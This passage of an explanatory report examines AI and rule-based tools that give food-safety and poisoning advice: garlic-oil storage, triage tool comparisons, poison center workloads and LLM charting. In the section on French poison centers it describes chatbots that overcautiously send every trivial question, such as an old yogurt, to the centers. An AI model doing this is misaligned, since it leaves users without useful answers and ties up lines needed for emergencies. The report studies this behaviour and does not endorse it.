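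### How a summary can merge the two methods

A model that reads the entire Georgia page might write, "Heat the oil to 180°F, add the garlic, and store it at room temperature in a dark bottle." Every instruction is on the page, but the heating step comes from the method without acid and the storage instructions come from the method that uses acid. SourceCheckup checks each statement separately, so it could pass every part of this answer.

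Some web pages already contain a mixture of this kind. The Olive Oil Standard's *How to Make Garlic Olive Oil* has a recipe for "longer shelf storage without refrigeration" that soaks the garlic in lemon juice or vinegar for five minutes, whereas the tested method soaks it in citric acid for 24 hours. The recipe's oil then goes into the refrigerator or "a cool, dark place", for use within three to four months. The page correctly explains that the acid is there because a pH below 4.6 stops the bacterium. A model could retrieve this page, summarize it faithfully and still give advice that extension services consider unsafe.

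### What a safe excerpt must include

An excerpt about garlic oil has to make clear whether the advice is for acidified garlic, where to keep the oil and for how long. One sentence on the UGA Extension page covers nearly all of this, explaining that this method uses no acid to stop bacteria, so the oil "must be kept in the refrigerator and discarded 4 days after being made".

The refrigerator advice is also safer to show by mistake. It would lead a cook who had acidified the garlic to throw away some good oil, but the room-temperature advice could lead a cook who hadn't to poison a family. If the system doesn't know how the cook prepared the garlic, it should give the refrigerator advice. It could also ask, "Did you soak the garlic in citric acid for 24 hours?"

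The advice on storing garlic in oil at room temperature should appear only with the full acid recipe, including the ratio and the warning against substitutes. The recipe takes up most of a page, so a system that extracts the shortest passage that seems to answer the question would probably leave it out.

Neither method helps a cook whose jar has already been on the counter for a week. According to Nummer and colleagues, the FDA urged consumers in 1993 to immediately throw out any such mixture they had stored unrefrigerated. Refrigerating the jar would not remove any toxin that had already formed.

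### When official pages disagree

Nummer and colleagues reviewed extension services' advice on garlic in oil and found refrigerator storage limits ranging from three days to three weeks. The table compares some of those limits with the review's own advice and with advice from more recent pages.

| Source | Ingredients | Time in the refrigerator |
|---|---|---|
| University of Georgia, 1998 | Herbs or pesto | 3 days |
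| Colorado State University, 2006 | Garlic | 10 days |
| Oregon State University, 2009 | Raw or cooked garlic | 3 weeks |
| Nummer and colleagues, 2011 | Vegetables or herbs | 4 days |
| Penn State Extension, 2024 | Fresh herbs | 2 to 4 days |
| Penn State Extension, 2024 | Dried herbs | 3 months |
| UGA Extension, 2024 | Fresh or dried garlic and herbs | 4 days |

The limits for fresh ingredients may differ partly because they suit different refrigerator temperatures. For food stored without oxygen and protected only by cold, the review cites limits of under ten days at 3–5°C and under four days at 5–10°C. Colorado's ten days would therefore roughly suit a cold refrigerator, and Georgia's four days a warmer one. Three weeks would be safe only below 3°C. In a survey of 939 American home refrigerators, 27.4% were warmer than 5°C, and many people have no refrigerator thermometer.

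Sources also disagree about dried ingredients. Georgia applies the four-day limit to them too, because a cook can't tell whether they are dry enough, and even small pockets of moisture could let bacteria grow.

A system that found all these pages should not combine them. "Refrigerate for between three days and three weeks" would be faithful to the sources but of no practical use, and a compromise of ten days would be too long for a warm refrigerator. Four days is the best figure to quote for fresh garlic in the US. It is recent, it suits the refrigerators people actually have, and following it costs no more than a little oil. (The strictest figure isn't always the safest choice, since too low a dose of a medicine can also do harm.)

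The agreement between Georgia and the 2011 review is weaker support than it looks, because one of the review's four authors worked at the University of Georgia. The exact number of days matters less than whether the garlic in oil is kept in the refrigerator or on the counter. The review found no reported outbreak from a properly refrigerated product.

Authorities in different countries can disagree about the method. At the time of the review, Australia's national science agency recommended adding at least one part vinegar to three parts vegetables by weight before covering them with oil. American extension services don't accept vinegar in the Idaho recipe because nobody has tested it in that recipe. Both positions may be sound, since they concern different recipes. A summary would be dangerous if it combined the Australian use of vinegar with the American room-temperature storage. A system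 should choose one authority, preferably from the asker's own country, and take the whole procedure from it.

The date of the source also matters. In 2011, Nummer and colleagues correctly wrote that no validated method existed for home cooks, but the Idaho researchers published one three years later.

### Tests of AI food-safety advice

Demirsoy and Dikici (2026), in *Investigating the Readability and Quality of AI Systems to Trending Questions*, entered the 15 most common Google searches about food poisoning into GPT-4o, DeepSeek V2, Mistral Large and Google's search engine. Two experts rated every answer without knowing which system had produced it. One of the scales they used, DISCERN, has 16 items on topics such as reliability and treatment options, with total scores from 16 to 80.

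The two experts gave DeepSeek scores of 74 and 75, ChatGPT 62 and 61, and Google 30 and 34. On a five-point scale, DeepSeek got the top mark in 21 of 30 ratings, ChatGPT in 19 and Google in one. Google's answers were the easiest to read, at about a ninth-grade level, but American health bodies recommend a sixth-grade level for patients.

These scores don't show that the chatbots were right. Demirsoy and Dikici state that neither scale measures medical accuracy, although they later describe the chatbots' answers as "accurate". A long, well-organized answer could have scored well even if it gave a wrong storage time, and a short, correct answer would lose points for omissions. The questions quoted in the paper are about being ill, such as how to recognize *Salmonella*, and none is about storing food.

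The study is also weak evidence on quoting versus generating, because it's unclear how much of the text in the Google answers was generated by a model. The study describes these answers as AI-generated overviews in one place, but in another it attributes their low scores to the way search engines retrieve existing pages.

The University of Idaho has published two tests of a different kind of advice, the documents that food businesses need. In *Does ChatGPT Get Food Safety?*, Verburg-Hamlett (2024) asked ChatGPT for a hazard analysis of raw milk, a hygiene policy and a procedure for cleaning a mixer. Some of the results were promising, but others fell well short.

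In a second bulletin, *Can Chatbots Develop Food-Safety Programs?*, Verburg-Hamlett (2026) requested three more documents from GPT-4o. Each section earned one point if its information was correct, or partial credit if it was incomplete or potentially misleading. The supplier questionnaire scored 82.1%, the pest-control program 86.1% and the internal audit policy 97.7%.

The most serious error was in the pest-control program, which put bait stations and monitoring blocks inside the plant. Verburg-Hamlett explains that both belong strictly outdoors and that only live traps are suitable inside. The section with this error got half a point, the same as a section whose main fault was including the pest-control company's details, which would mean extra paperwork whenever the company changed. The overall score of 86.1% is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous the errors are. Verburg-Hamlett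 concludes that chatbots save time on first drafts but that a trained professional must check the results.

This evidence is very limited. The second bulletin reports one person's grades for one answer to each of three prompts. None of these studies measured how often a current chatbot gives unsafe advice about storing or preserving food at home. Meanwhile, professionals in a survey described in Food Safety Magazine's *Food Safety Insights* reported using chatbots to draft hazard plans and operating procedures.

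Researchers also know little about how good the human advice is. *Are Midwest Region Extension Professionals Prepared to Answer Food Safety Questions* describes a survey of extension staff on the correct final cooking temperatures of various protein sources. Of the 52 people who were sent the survey, 16 responded.

### Hotlines and tested recipes

Public bodies mostly handle these questions with text that experts have fixed in advance. They publish temperature charts for cooking, such as the one that lists 165°F for chicken, and preserving recipes that cooks must follow without changes. The National Center for Home Food Preservation, which started with money from the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), collects research-based instructions for canning, drying, freezing and other methods.

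When a chart or recipe doesn't answer a question, people can call the USDA's Meat and Poultry Hotline, which has taken consumers' questions since 1985. USDA (2017) announced longer hours for the hotline, and according to FSIS it is now open from 10 a.m. to 6 p.m. Eastern Time, Monday to Friday, in English and Spanish. Its food-safety specialists have answered more than two million calls. KIRO 7's *Ask the experts* (2026) listed the USDA among the turkey hotlines open for Thanksgiving this November. The hotline's published questions and answers moved to a new website in March, according to FSIS's *Constituent Update* (2026).

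A cook who is unsure on Saturday whether a jar is safe can throw it away or leave it uneaten until the hotline opens on Monday. Anyone who has eaten from the jar and feels ill should get medical help at once.

Extension services also advise people not to rely on AI for food-preservation recipes. In Oklahoma State University Extension's *Trust the Science and Preserve Food with Confidence* (2026), the food-safety specialist Christi Evans warns that AI-generated information looks reliable but not every recipe online is safe. Small changes in ingredients, acidity, processing time or jar size can make preserved food dangerous. Low-acid foods such as vegetables and meat need a pressure canner, while a boiling-water bath is enough for most fruit and jam, and the two methods aren't interchangeable. Evans recommends the extension service's own publications, the USDA's canning guide, the National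 Center and recipes from the canning company Ball.

Evans doesn't cite any test of AI recipes, and the objection applies just as well to family recipes and food blogs. But the objection doesn't depend on chatbots making many mistakes. The Idaho garlic recipe is safe because researchers measured the acidity it produces. A chatbot that changes the acid or the soaking time has written a new recipe whose acidity nobody has measured, even if it happens to be safe.

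Tested recipes cover very little. The homemade oil behind the 1999 Florida outbreak contained garlic, rosemary and thyme. Researchers have tested garlic and rosemary, but Penn State Extension says not to acidify them together because they need different ratios, and thyme is not among the tested ingredients. A chatbot could easily adapt the garlic recipe to include all three, but an extension specialist would have to tell the cook that there is no tested way to keep that oil on a shelf, and that it should be refrigerated for up to four days or frozen.

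## How poison centers answer, by telephone and online

American poison centers answer the phone at any hour, because a parent whose toddler has just swallowed a cleaning product can't wait. The first one opened at a Chicago hospital in 1953 and kept its information on index cards, as Metz, Marsolais and colleagues (2026) recount in *Poisoning Prevention, Treatment, and Detection as Public Health Investments*, a report for the research organization RAND. Today 53 accredited centers share one free national number. In 2023 they handled about 2.4 million cases and requests for information.

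There are now two websites designed to do part of the same job without a person answering. Their advice comes from rules written by experts, not from a language model. A 2026 study compared it with the advice of telephone staff.

### What happens during a call

The specialist who answers the phone starts by collecting facts that no database holds. According to *What happens when you call the poison center?*, a guide from the Northern New England Poison Center, callers should expect to give the patient's age and approximate weight, the exact name of the product, and how much of it the patient swallowed, breathed in or got on their skin. Jennifer Malloy, a pharmacist at Maryland's center, also asks when it happened, whether there are symptoms and whether the product was in its original container. A cleaner that someone has poured into a water bottle, for example, may have no label.

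For a medicine, several of these facts combine into one number:

dose per kilogram = volume swallowed × strength ÷ body weight

Suppose a child drinks 10 ml of the British liquid paracetamol for ages six and over, which contains 250 mg in every 5 ml. The child has taken 500 mg, which is 50 mg per kilogram for a child who weighs 10 kg but 25 mg per kilogram for one who weighs 20 kg. If the bottle held infant liquid, both doses would be about half as large. A caller who says "she drank some Calpol" hasn't given the volume, the concentration or the child's weight, so the specialist has to get all three or help the caller estimate them.

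The time of swallowing matters because some symptoms take hours to appear. A child who seems fine after ten minutes may still become ill later.

The specialist also looks up the product in a national database. It had more than 427,000 entries at the time of the *2016 Annual Report of the University of Kansas Health System Poison Control*, and analysts at Poisindex, a commercial reference service, kept it up to date. The Kansas center had ten specialists, all pharmacists or nurses with critical-care training. Doctors who specialize in toxicology backed them up around the clock.

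Most people who call from home can stay there. The advice may be as simple as drinking some water or eating a popsicle. The New England center puts the share it manages at home at nearly nine in ten, and the Minnesota Regional Poison Center reports 93% for 2025. When a patient does need a hospital, the specialist asks which one is nearest and calls ahead. (Someone who has collapsed, is having a seizure or can't breathe properly needs an ambulance first.)

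After the first call, specialists phone back to check on the patient, change the advice if necessary and record the outcome. The Oklahoma center made 34,335 follow-up calls for 31,462 human cases in 2025, about 1.1 per case, according to *RAND Study Shows U.S. Poison Centers Save Nation Billions Each Year* (2026). Following up gives a specialist who judged the risk too low a chance to discover the mistake.

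*Tele-triaging*, an interview study of pharmacists at the poisons center in New South Wales, Australia, found that they rely on flexible judgment that develops with experience, unlike algorithm-driven systems. This flexibility helps with cases that nobody foresaw, but it presumably also means that two specialists sometimes give different advice about the same case.

### Britain puts a database before the telephone

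In Britain, parents normally call the NHS's 111 line, or NHS 24 in Scotland, rather than the national poisons service. The staff who answer can look the substance up in TOXBASE, a database that covers more than 21,000 potential poisons and is open to health professionals but not the public. If the entry isn't enough, they can phone the national service, where a specialist grades the severity with a standard score and can pass the case to a consultant, a senior hospital doctor.

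The National Poisons Information Service (2025) counted 44,717 calls about patients in the year to March 2025. Of these, 46.8% came from the two NHS advice lines, and only 2,487 (5.6%) went on to a consultant. In the same year, British health workers opened TOXBASE pages about 2.6 million times, or 57 times for every call. One patient can account for several page views, but health workers clearly get most of their answers from the written entries. The service warns that its telephone staff could not handle the extra calls if TOXBASE became unavailable or went out of date.

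Keeping it current takes constant work. Staff wrote or updated 4,041 entries that year, equivalent to about a sixth of all the pages.

British callers therefore often get an answer based on fixed text written by experts, but a trained person first checks that the text fits the patient. The service acknowledges that TOXBASE "cannot provide all the answers for individual patients or complex cases", which is why the telephone line exists.

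### Do the calls prevent hospital visits?

Both countries' services say their advice avoids unnecessary hospital trips. Rutgers' *Calling the Poison Center Could Prevent Many ER Visits For Young Kids* describes a study that gives some idea of how many trips a call could avoid. The study covered a random sample of 348 children under six who had gone to a New Jersey emergency department in 2022 after a suspected poisoning. None of the families had called the poison center first, and no doctor or ambulance crew had sent them.

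Two toxicologists reviewed each case, using only information that a parent could have given by phone before leaving home. They concluded that 38% of the children definitely didn't need emergency care and another 27% probably didn't. A 1983 study had judged 63% of similar visits unnecessary, so the share of unnecessary visits seems to have changed little in four decades among families who don't call a poison center.

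The sample came from cases that hospitals had reported to the center. Doctors may not have reported the most trivial ones, so the true share of unnecessary visits may be even higher. But judging a case on paper is easier than reassuring a frightened parent, and some families would have gone to the hospital whatever a specialist advised.

Metz and colleagues estimate that each dollar spent on American poison centers produces $16.77 in benefits, or about $3.1 billion a year. Under other assumptions, the return ranges from about $13 to $29. America's Poison Centers, the association that accredits the centers, paid for the study. Part of the result depends on what callers would have done without a center, which nobody can observe directly.

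The evidence that poison centers improve treatment is weaker. The guideline *Management of pharmaceutical and recreational drug poisoning* found no study that conclusively showed that consulting a center improves the care or survival of people poisoned by drugs. That finding concerns patients already under a doctor's care, and the guideline's experts still recommend a consultation for severe or complex cases. The case for calling is stronger for a parent deciding whether to leave home for medical care, because many such trips turn out to be avoidable.

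### Two online tools that follow rules

People who would rather not call can use one of two free online tools, webPOISONCONTROL or the Get Help tool on PoisonHelp.org (PoisonHelp for short), which belongs to America's Poison Centers. Both are fixed, expert-written procedures of the kind described at the start, so they neither quote a document nor generate text.

webPOISONCONTROL's *Get help online or by phone* explains that toxicologists wrote its algorithms. America's Poison Centers, in *AI Medical Diagnosis*, similarly distinguishes its own tool from ChatGPT because experts create, review and update every recommendation.

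The tools ask for different amounts of detail, though. This comparison comes from Chary, Reid and Litovitz, in *How Well do Online Triage Systems Agree with a Poison Control Call*, a poster presented at a toxicology conference in 2026:

| | webPOISONCONTROL | PoisonHelp |
|---|---|---|
| Types of contact covered | Swallowed, skin, bite or sting, eye, inhaled, injected | Swallowed, skin, bite or sting |
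| Age | Asks | Asks |
| Weight | Asks | Doesn't ask |
| Amount | Asks | Doesn't ask |
| Symptoms | Asks which ones | Asks whether there are any |
| Possible advice | Stay home, call a poison center, go to a hospital | Stay home, call a poison center |
| Afterwards | Automatic follow-up, with advice that changes if symptoms appear | No automatic follow-up |
| Live chat with a specialist | No | Yes |

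webPOISONCONTROL's *Help and FAQs* gives a median time of 2 minutes 16 seconds to reach a recommendation. Users who aren't sure of the details should guess high for the amount and low for the weight. Suppose a parent thinks that a child of 10 to 12 kg drank 5 to 10 ml of something. Entering 10 ml and 10 kg gives 1 ml per kilogram, while the opposite guesses would give about 0.4. If the parent's ranges are right, the true figure can't be higher than the one the program uses.

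The tool is also not for pregnant women, babies under six months, people over 79, pets, cases of self-harm, or anyone exposed to more than one product. People who have harmed themselves need to see a health professional at once. In the other cases, users should call. When the tool directs an eligible user to call, it can send a summary of the case to the local center, if that center takes part, so the specialist already has some information.

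An earlier study, summarized in webPOISONCONTROL's *Our research*, covered the first 9,256 cases users entered, all involving swallowed substances. The tool kept 73.3% at home, sent 2.1% to an emergency department and told 24.5% to call. Nobody reported a death or a major effect. But only 31.2% of the people kept at home, about 2,100 out of 6,800, received automatic follow-up, so the outcome for the other 4,700 is unknown. Someone would probably have noticed a serious poisoning, but the researchers might not have heard about it.

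### The 800-case comparison

Chary and colleagues examined how the two tools would have handled cases that telephone staff had already dealt with. They screened 1,274 cases from one poison center and excluded 474 as too complicated or otherwise unsuitable. Toxicologists then entered the details of the remaining 800 into both tools. Most were everyday accidents. Children under six made up 44% of the patients, and cleaning products were the largest group of substances, at 7.6%.

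The telephone staff had kept 93% of the patients at home. webPOISONCONTROL would have kept 62% there and PoisonHelp 17%. The full results show where the difference lies:

| Tool's advice | Staff kept patient at home (740) | Staff sent patient to a hospital (60) |
|---|---|---|
| webPOISONCONTROL: stay home | 496 | 3 |
| webPOISONCONTROL: call | 235 | 52 |
| webPOISONCONTROL: hospital | 9 | 5 |
| PoisonHelp: stay home | 137 | 1 |
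| PoisonHelp: call | 603 | 59 |

Of the 60 patients whom staff sent to a hospital, webPOISONCONTROL would have left three at home (5%) and PoisonHelp one (1.7%). Nearly all the others would have been told to call, and a specialist could then have referred them to a hospital.

None of the four disagreements looks dangerous. The researchers concluded that the staff had been too cautious in two of webPOISONCONTROL's three cases, and that the third was a non-urgent psychiatric evaluation. In PoisonHelp's case, a toddler had swallowed an object. An x-ray showed it in the lower abdomen, and the hospital sent the child home.

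webPOISONCONTROL was sometimes stricter than the staff. It would have sent nine patients to a hospital whom the staff had kept at home. Five had taken a double dose of something, and two were adults who had swallowed opioids with no naloxone (the antidote) at hand. One had a caustic substance in the eye, and one had swallowed a trace of something with no known safe threshold, although experts generally consider it safe. A rule can't weigh that last sort of consideration unless someone has written it in, whereas a specialist can.

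PoisonHelp told so many people to call mainly because it collects less information about them. It doesn't cover eye exposures, inhaled substances, injections or more than one type of contact, but only 180 of the 800 cases involved any of these, so at least 482 of its 662 recommendations to call must have had another cause. The most likely one is that it doesn't collect the amount. Because the program can't distinguish a lick of a product from a cupful, it has to treat both with caution unless the product is harmless in any quantity.

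### Extra calls against missed cases

Staff had sent the patient to the hospital in 3 of the 499 cases where webPOISONCONTROL recommended home care (0.6%) and in 1 of the 138 where PoisonHelp did (0.7%). PoisonHelp missed fewer hospital cases because it recommended home care far less often, so its lower count doesn't mean that its recommendations to stay home were more reliable.

PoisonHelp's advice to call also does little to distinguish hospital cases from other patients. About 9% of the people it told to call were hospital cases, compared with 7.5% of all 800 patients. Among those webPOISONCONTROL told to call, 18% were. PoisonHelp comes fairly close to telling everyone to call, which would have missed no hospital cases.

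The extra caution has a price that can be worked out from the table. PoisonHelp produced 662 calls and webPOISONCONTROL 287, a difference of 375, and it left two fewer hospital cases at home:

375 extra calls ÷ 2 fewer missed cases ≈ 188 calls per case

So PoisonHelp's approach is worthwhile if missing one such case is at least 188 times as bad as an unnecessary call. That is obviously true if the missed case is a child who dies, but probably not if it is a toddler who would have had an x-ray and gone home. Metz and colleagues put the average cost of a human case at $85, so the 375 extra calls would cost about $32,000, though simple calls presumably cost less than average.

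On these 800 cases, webPOISONCONTROL's trade-off seems better. But 60 hospital cases are too few to rule out a rare, serious mistake. If a tool left one in 20 such patients at home when that was dangerous, a sample of 60 would have about a 5% chance (0.95⁶⁰) of including no example.

Besides costing money, unnecessary calls add to poison centers' workload, as French centers found this year. Google launched AI Overviews in France on July 23. Jérôme Langrand, head of the Paris center, says in Noovo Info's *«Manger du moisi, c’est grave?»* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, that calls then rose sharply, at times more than doubling. At least half the callers mention having consulted Google, ChatGPT or something similar. Some apologize for calling about something that seems harmless, explaining that the AI frightened them and gave them the number. They ask about a yogurt one day past its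 date, or a salad that had a slug in it.

In July and August, calls rose by 22% in Toulouse, 33% in Lyon, 51% in Bordeaux and 78% in Marseille, where the increase has since reached 140%. AI may not be the whole explanation, because the increases differ so much between cities, but the timing and the callers' own accounts make it the most likely main cause.

The Marseille center gets about 40 calls an hour in the evening, and one person covers the night. It has a single line, which emergency doctors also use when a patient in a coma urgently needs an antidote. An unnecessary referral can therefore delay help for someone else, especially when the line is busy. The centers have asked the government for €2 million a year and are considering a recorded message asking callers without symptoms to ring back during working hours. One of their doctors wrote to Google, Mistral AI, ChatGPT and Claude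 about improving their answers, and had received no reply by late November.

An AI system that refers every question to an expert looks safe if one counts only its own mistakes, but the French centers have to answer the resulting calls. A tool like webPOISONCONTROL could spare them some of these calls, because it can tell a user to stay home and explain why, based on the amount and the child.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

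The comparison probably overstates how well both tools would work for parents, because toxicologists entered the data. Toxicologists know which ingredient matters and how to estimate a mouthful. A parent may pick the wrong product from a list or guess the wrong amount, just as participants in the British trial by Bean and colleagues left out symptoms. Set questions should prevent some of these mistakes, such as forgetting to mention the weight, but the poster has no data on how many.

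The exclusions matter too. The 474 excluded cases made up 37% of those screened:

- 152 patients were already on their way to a hospital.
- 135 had harmed themselves.
- 96 had taken more than one substance.
- 68 were too young, too old or of unknown age.
- 16 had taken something unknown.
- 7 were pregnant.

Apart from the patients already on their way, this list closely follows the limits that webPOISONCONTROL sets for its users. That makes sense for testing the tool on the cases it is meant for, but the 62% applies only to those cases. All the data also came from one center, and other centers may send more or fewer people to the hospital.

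The poster carries webPOISONCONTROL's name and gives a contact address at that tool's website. So the organization behind one of the two tools chose the comparison, and its researchers decided which disagreements mattered. The counts are clear enough for a reader to recalculate, and some, such as the nine stricter recommendations, are unfavorable to the tool. An independent group should repeat the study with parents doing the typing.

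Chary and colleagues also report that statistical agreement with the telephone staff was "fair" for webPOISONCONTROL and "minimal" for PoisonHelp. These labels are a little unfair to both tools, because staff who are already on the phone can't advise a patient to call. A tool that gives this advice therefore always counts as disagreeing with them, even when calling is sensible.

### The centers' case against chatbots

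Poison centers advise the public to call them rather than rely on chatbots. Craig Smollin, a medical director at the California Poison Control System, argues in the Oakdale Leader's *Risk concerns when asking AI health questions* that AI assistants can explain what a substance is but "can't safely evaluate an exposure", because the risk depends on age, weight, dose, timing and the exact product. Smollin adds that chatbots may give good advice at first and then unsafe answers when a user rephrases the question. America's Poison Centers adds in *AI Medical Diagnosis* that the texts behind a model's answers may be wrong or out of date.

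webPOISONCONTROL is also a computer program, and it evaluates exposures using those same facts. A chatbot could ask for them too, so the first argument is weaker than it seems. But toxicologists chose webPOISONCONTROL's questions and thresholds in advance, while nobody has reviewed which questions a chatbot will ask or which thresholds it will use. According to OpenAI, current models are better at asking questions than the ones in the British trial, but a parent can't tell whether a chatbot has left out the crucial question, as happened when researchers tried to recreate the bromide case.

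The centers also have an interest in people calling them. Requests for information have fallen since the early 2010s, possibly because people look things up online, and Metz and colleagues found that funding for the centers' essential work, adjusted for inflation, fell from $190.0 million in 2011 to $175.2 million in 2024. The medical argument may still be right, but that interest is a reason to look for evidence of how chatbots behave.

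Some of that evidence is favorable. Rutgers' *Even AI Knows Its Limits* describes a 32-year-old pregnant woman in New Jersey who accidentally took her husband's antidepressant and asked an AI platform what to do. The platform offered no diagnosis or treatment and advised her to call the Poison Help line. Within minutes she was talking to specialists, who considered the medicine, the stage of her pregnancy and other details before advising her. Diane Calello, the poison center's medical director, was most interested that the platform had recognized it couldn't provide the assessment she needed.

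This is one case, and a poison center is unlikely to hear about people whom a chatbot wrongly reassures, because they don't call. But the referral was right, and webPOISONCONTROL would also have referred the pregnant woman, because it doesn't handle pregnancy. The French yogurt calls show the opposite problem. A system has to be able to tell the pregnant woman's case from that of someone with an old yogurt, for whom giving out the number is poor advice.

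A test from May 2026 suggests that AI models are good at toxicology. *Comparative Accuracy of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Complex Toxic Exposures* (Brown, Schwab and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 25 descriptions of patients with rare or complicated poisonings. Perplexity, Gemini and OpenEvidence each diagnosed 24 correctly (96%), and the other four models each diagnosed 22 or 23 (88% or 92%). A difference of one or two cases could easily be chance.

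The models' treatment advice was less dependable. Their initial treatment plans were good in 84% to 100% of cases, but DeepSeek and Gemini were more prone to unsupported recommendations, even though Gemini was among the best at identifying the poison. GPT-4 occasionally gave specific drug doses or antidote details that needed careful checking.

The test also measured diagnosis, which most parents don't need. A parent holding the bottle knows what the child swallowed and wants to know whether that amount is dangerous for this child. The test gave the models complete descriptions of patients and didn't ask them to choose between home and hospital. The models in the British trial were much better at diagnosis than at making that choice, so high scores on diagnosis are weak evidence that a chatbot can do a poison specialist's job. They are better evidence that it could help a doctor who sees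 strange symptoms and hasn't thought of poisoning.

### Letting AI write up the call

AI can also save specialists time without advising anyone. Every call needs a written record, and French staff complain about how long these records take to write. In *Use of large language models to optimize poison center charting*, Matsler, Pepin and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 on transcripts of real calls from hospitals, with identifying details removed. The model summarized each call and put the vital signs, test results, treatments and recommendations into tables.

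Seven reviewers, including poison specialists and toxicologists, graded the summaries. They considered 80% fit to go into the medical record as written, and the rest could often be fixed by adding or deleting a word or phrase. In the tables, 91% of the data points were correct. The study was small, and when reviewers graded three cases a second time, they changed some of their scores.

Writing records for hospital patients may be harder, since these include a treatment plan. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation of Initial Senior Physician Ward Records*, a study of patients with acute poisoning, found that DeepSeek did about as well as physicians in cases involving pesticides or natural toxins such as wasp venom, but ChatGPT did significantly worse.

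An error rate of 9% would be alarming in advice to a parent, and it is also too high for a record that nobody checks, because the next specialist may rely on it when making the follow-up call. A busy specialist might be tempted to approve a neat chart with a wrong number in it, since the reviewers preferred GPT-4's charts to the existing ones even when they judged GPT-4's unfit to file without corrections. But the specialist has just had the conversation and can compare the chart with the recording, so they are much better placed to catch a mistake than a parent reading a dose on a screen.
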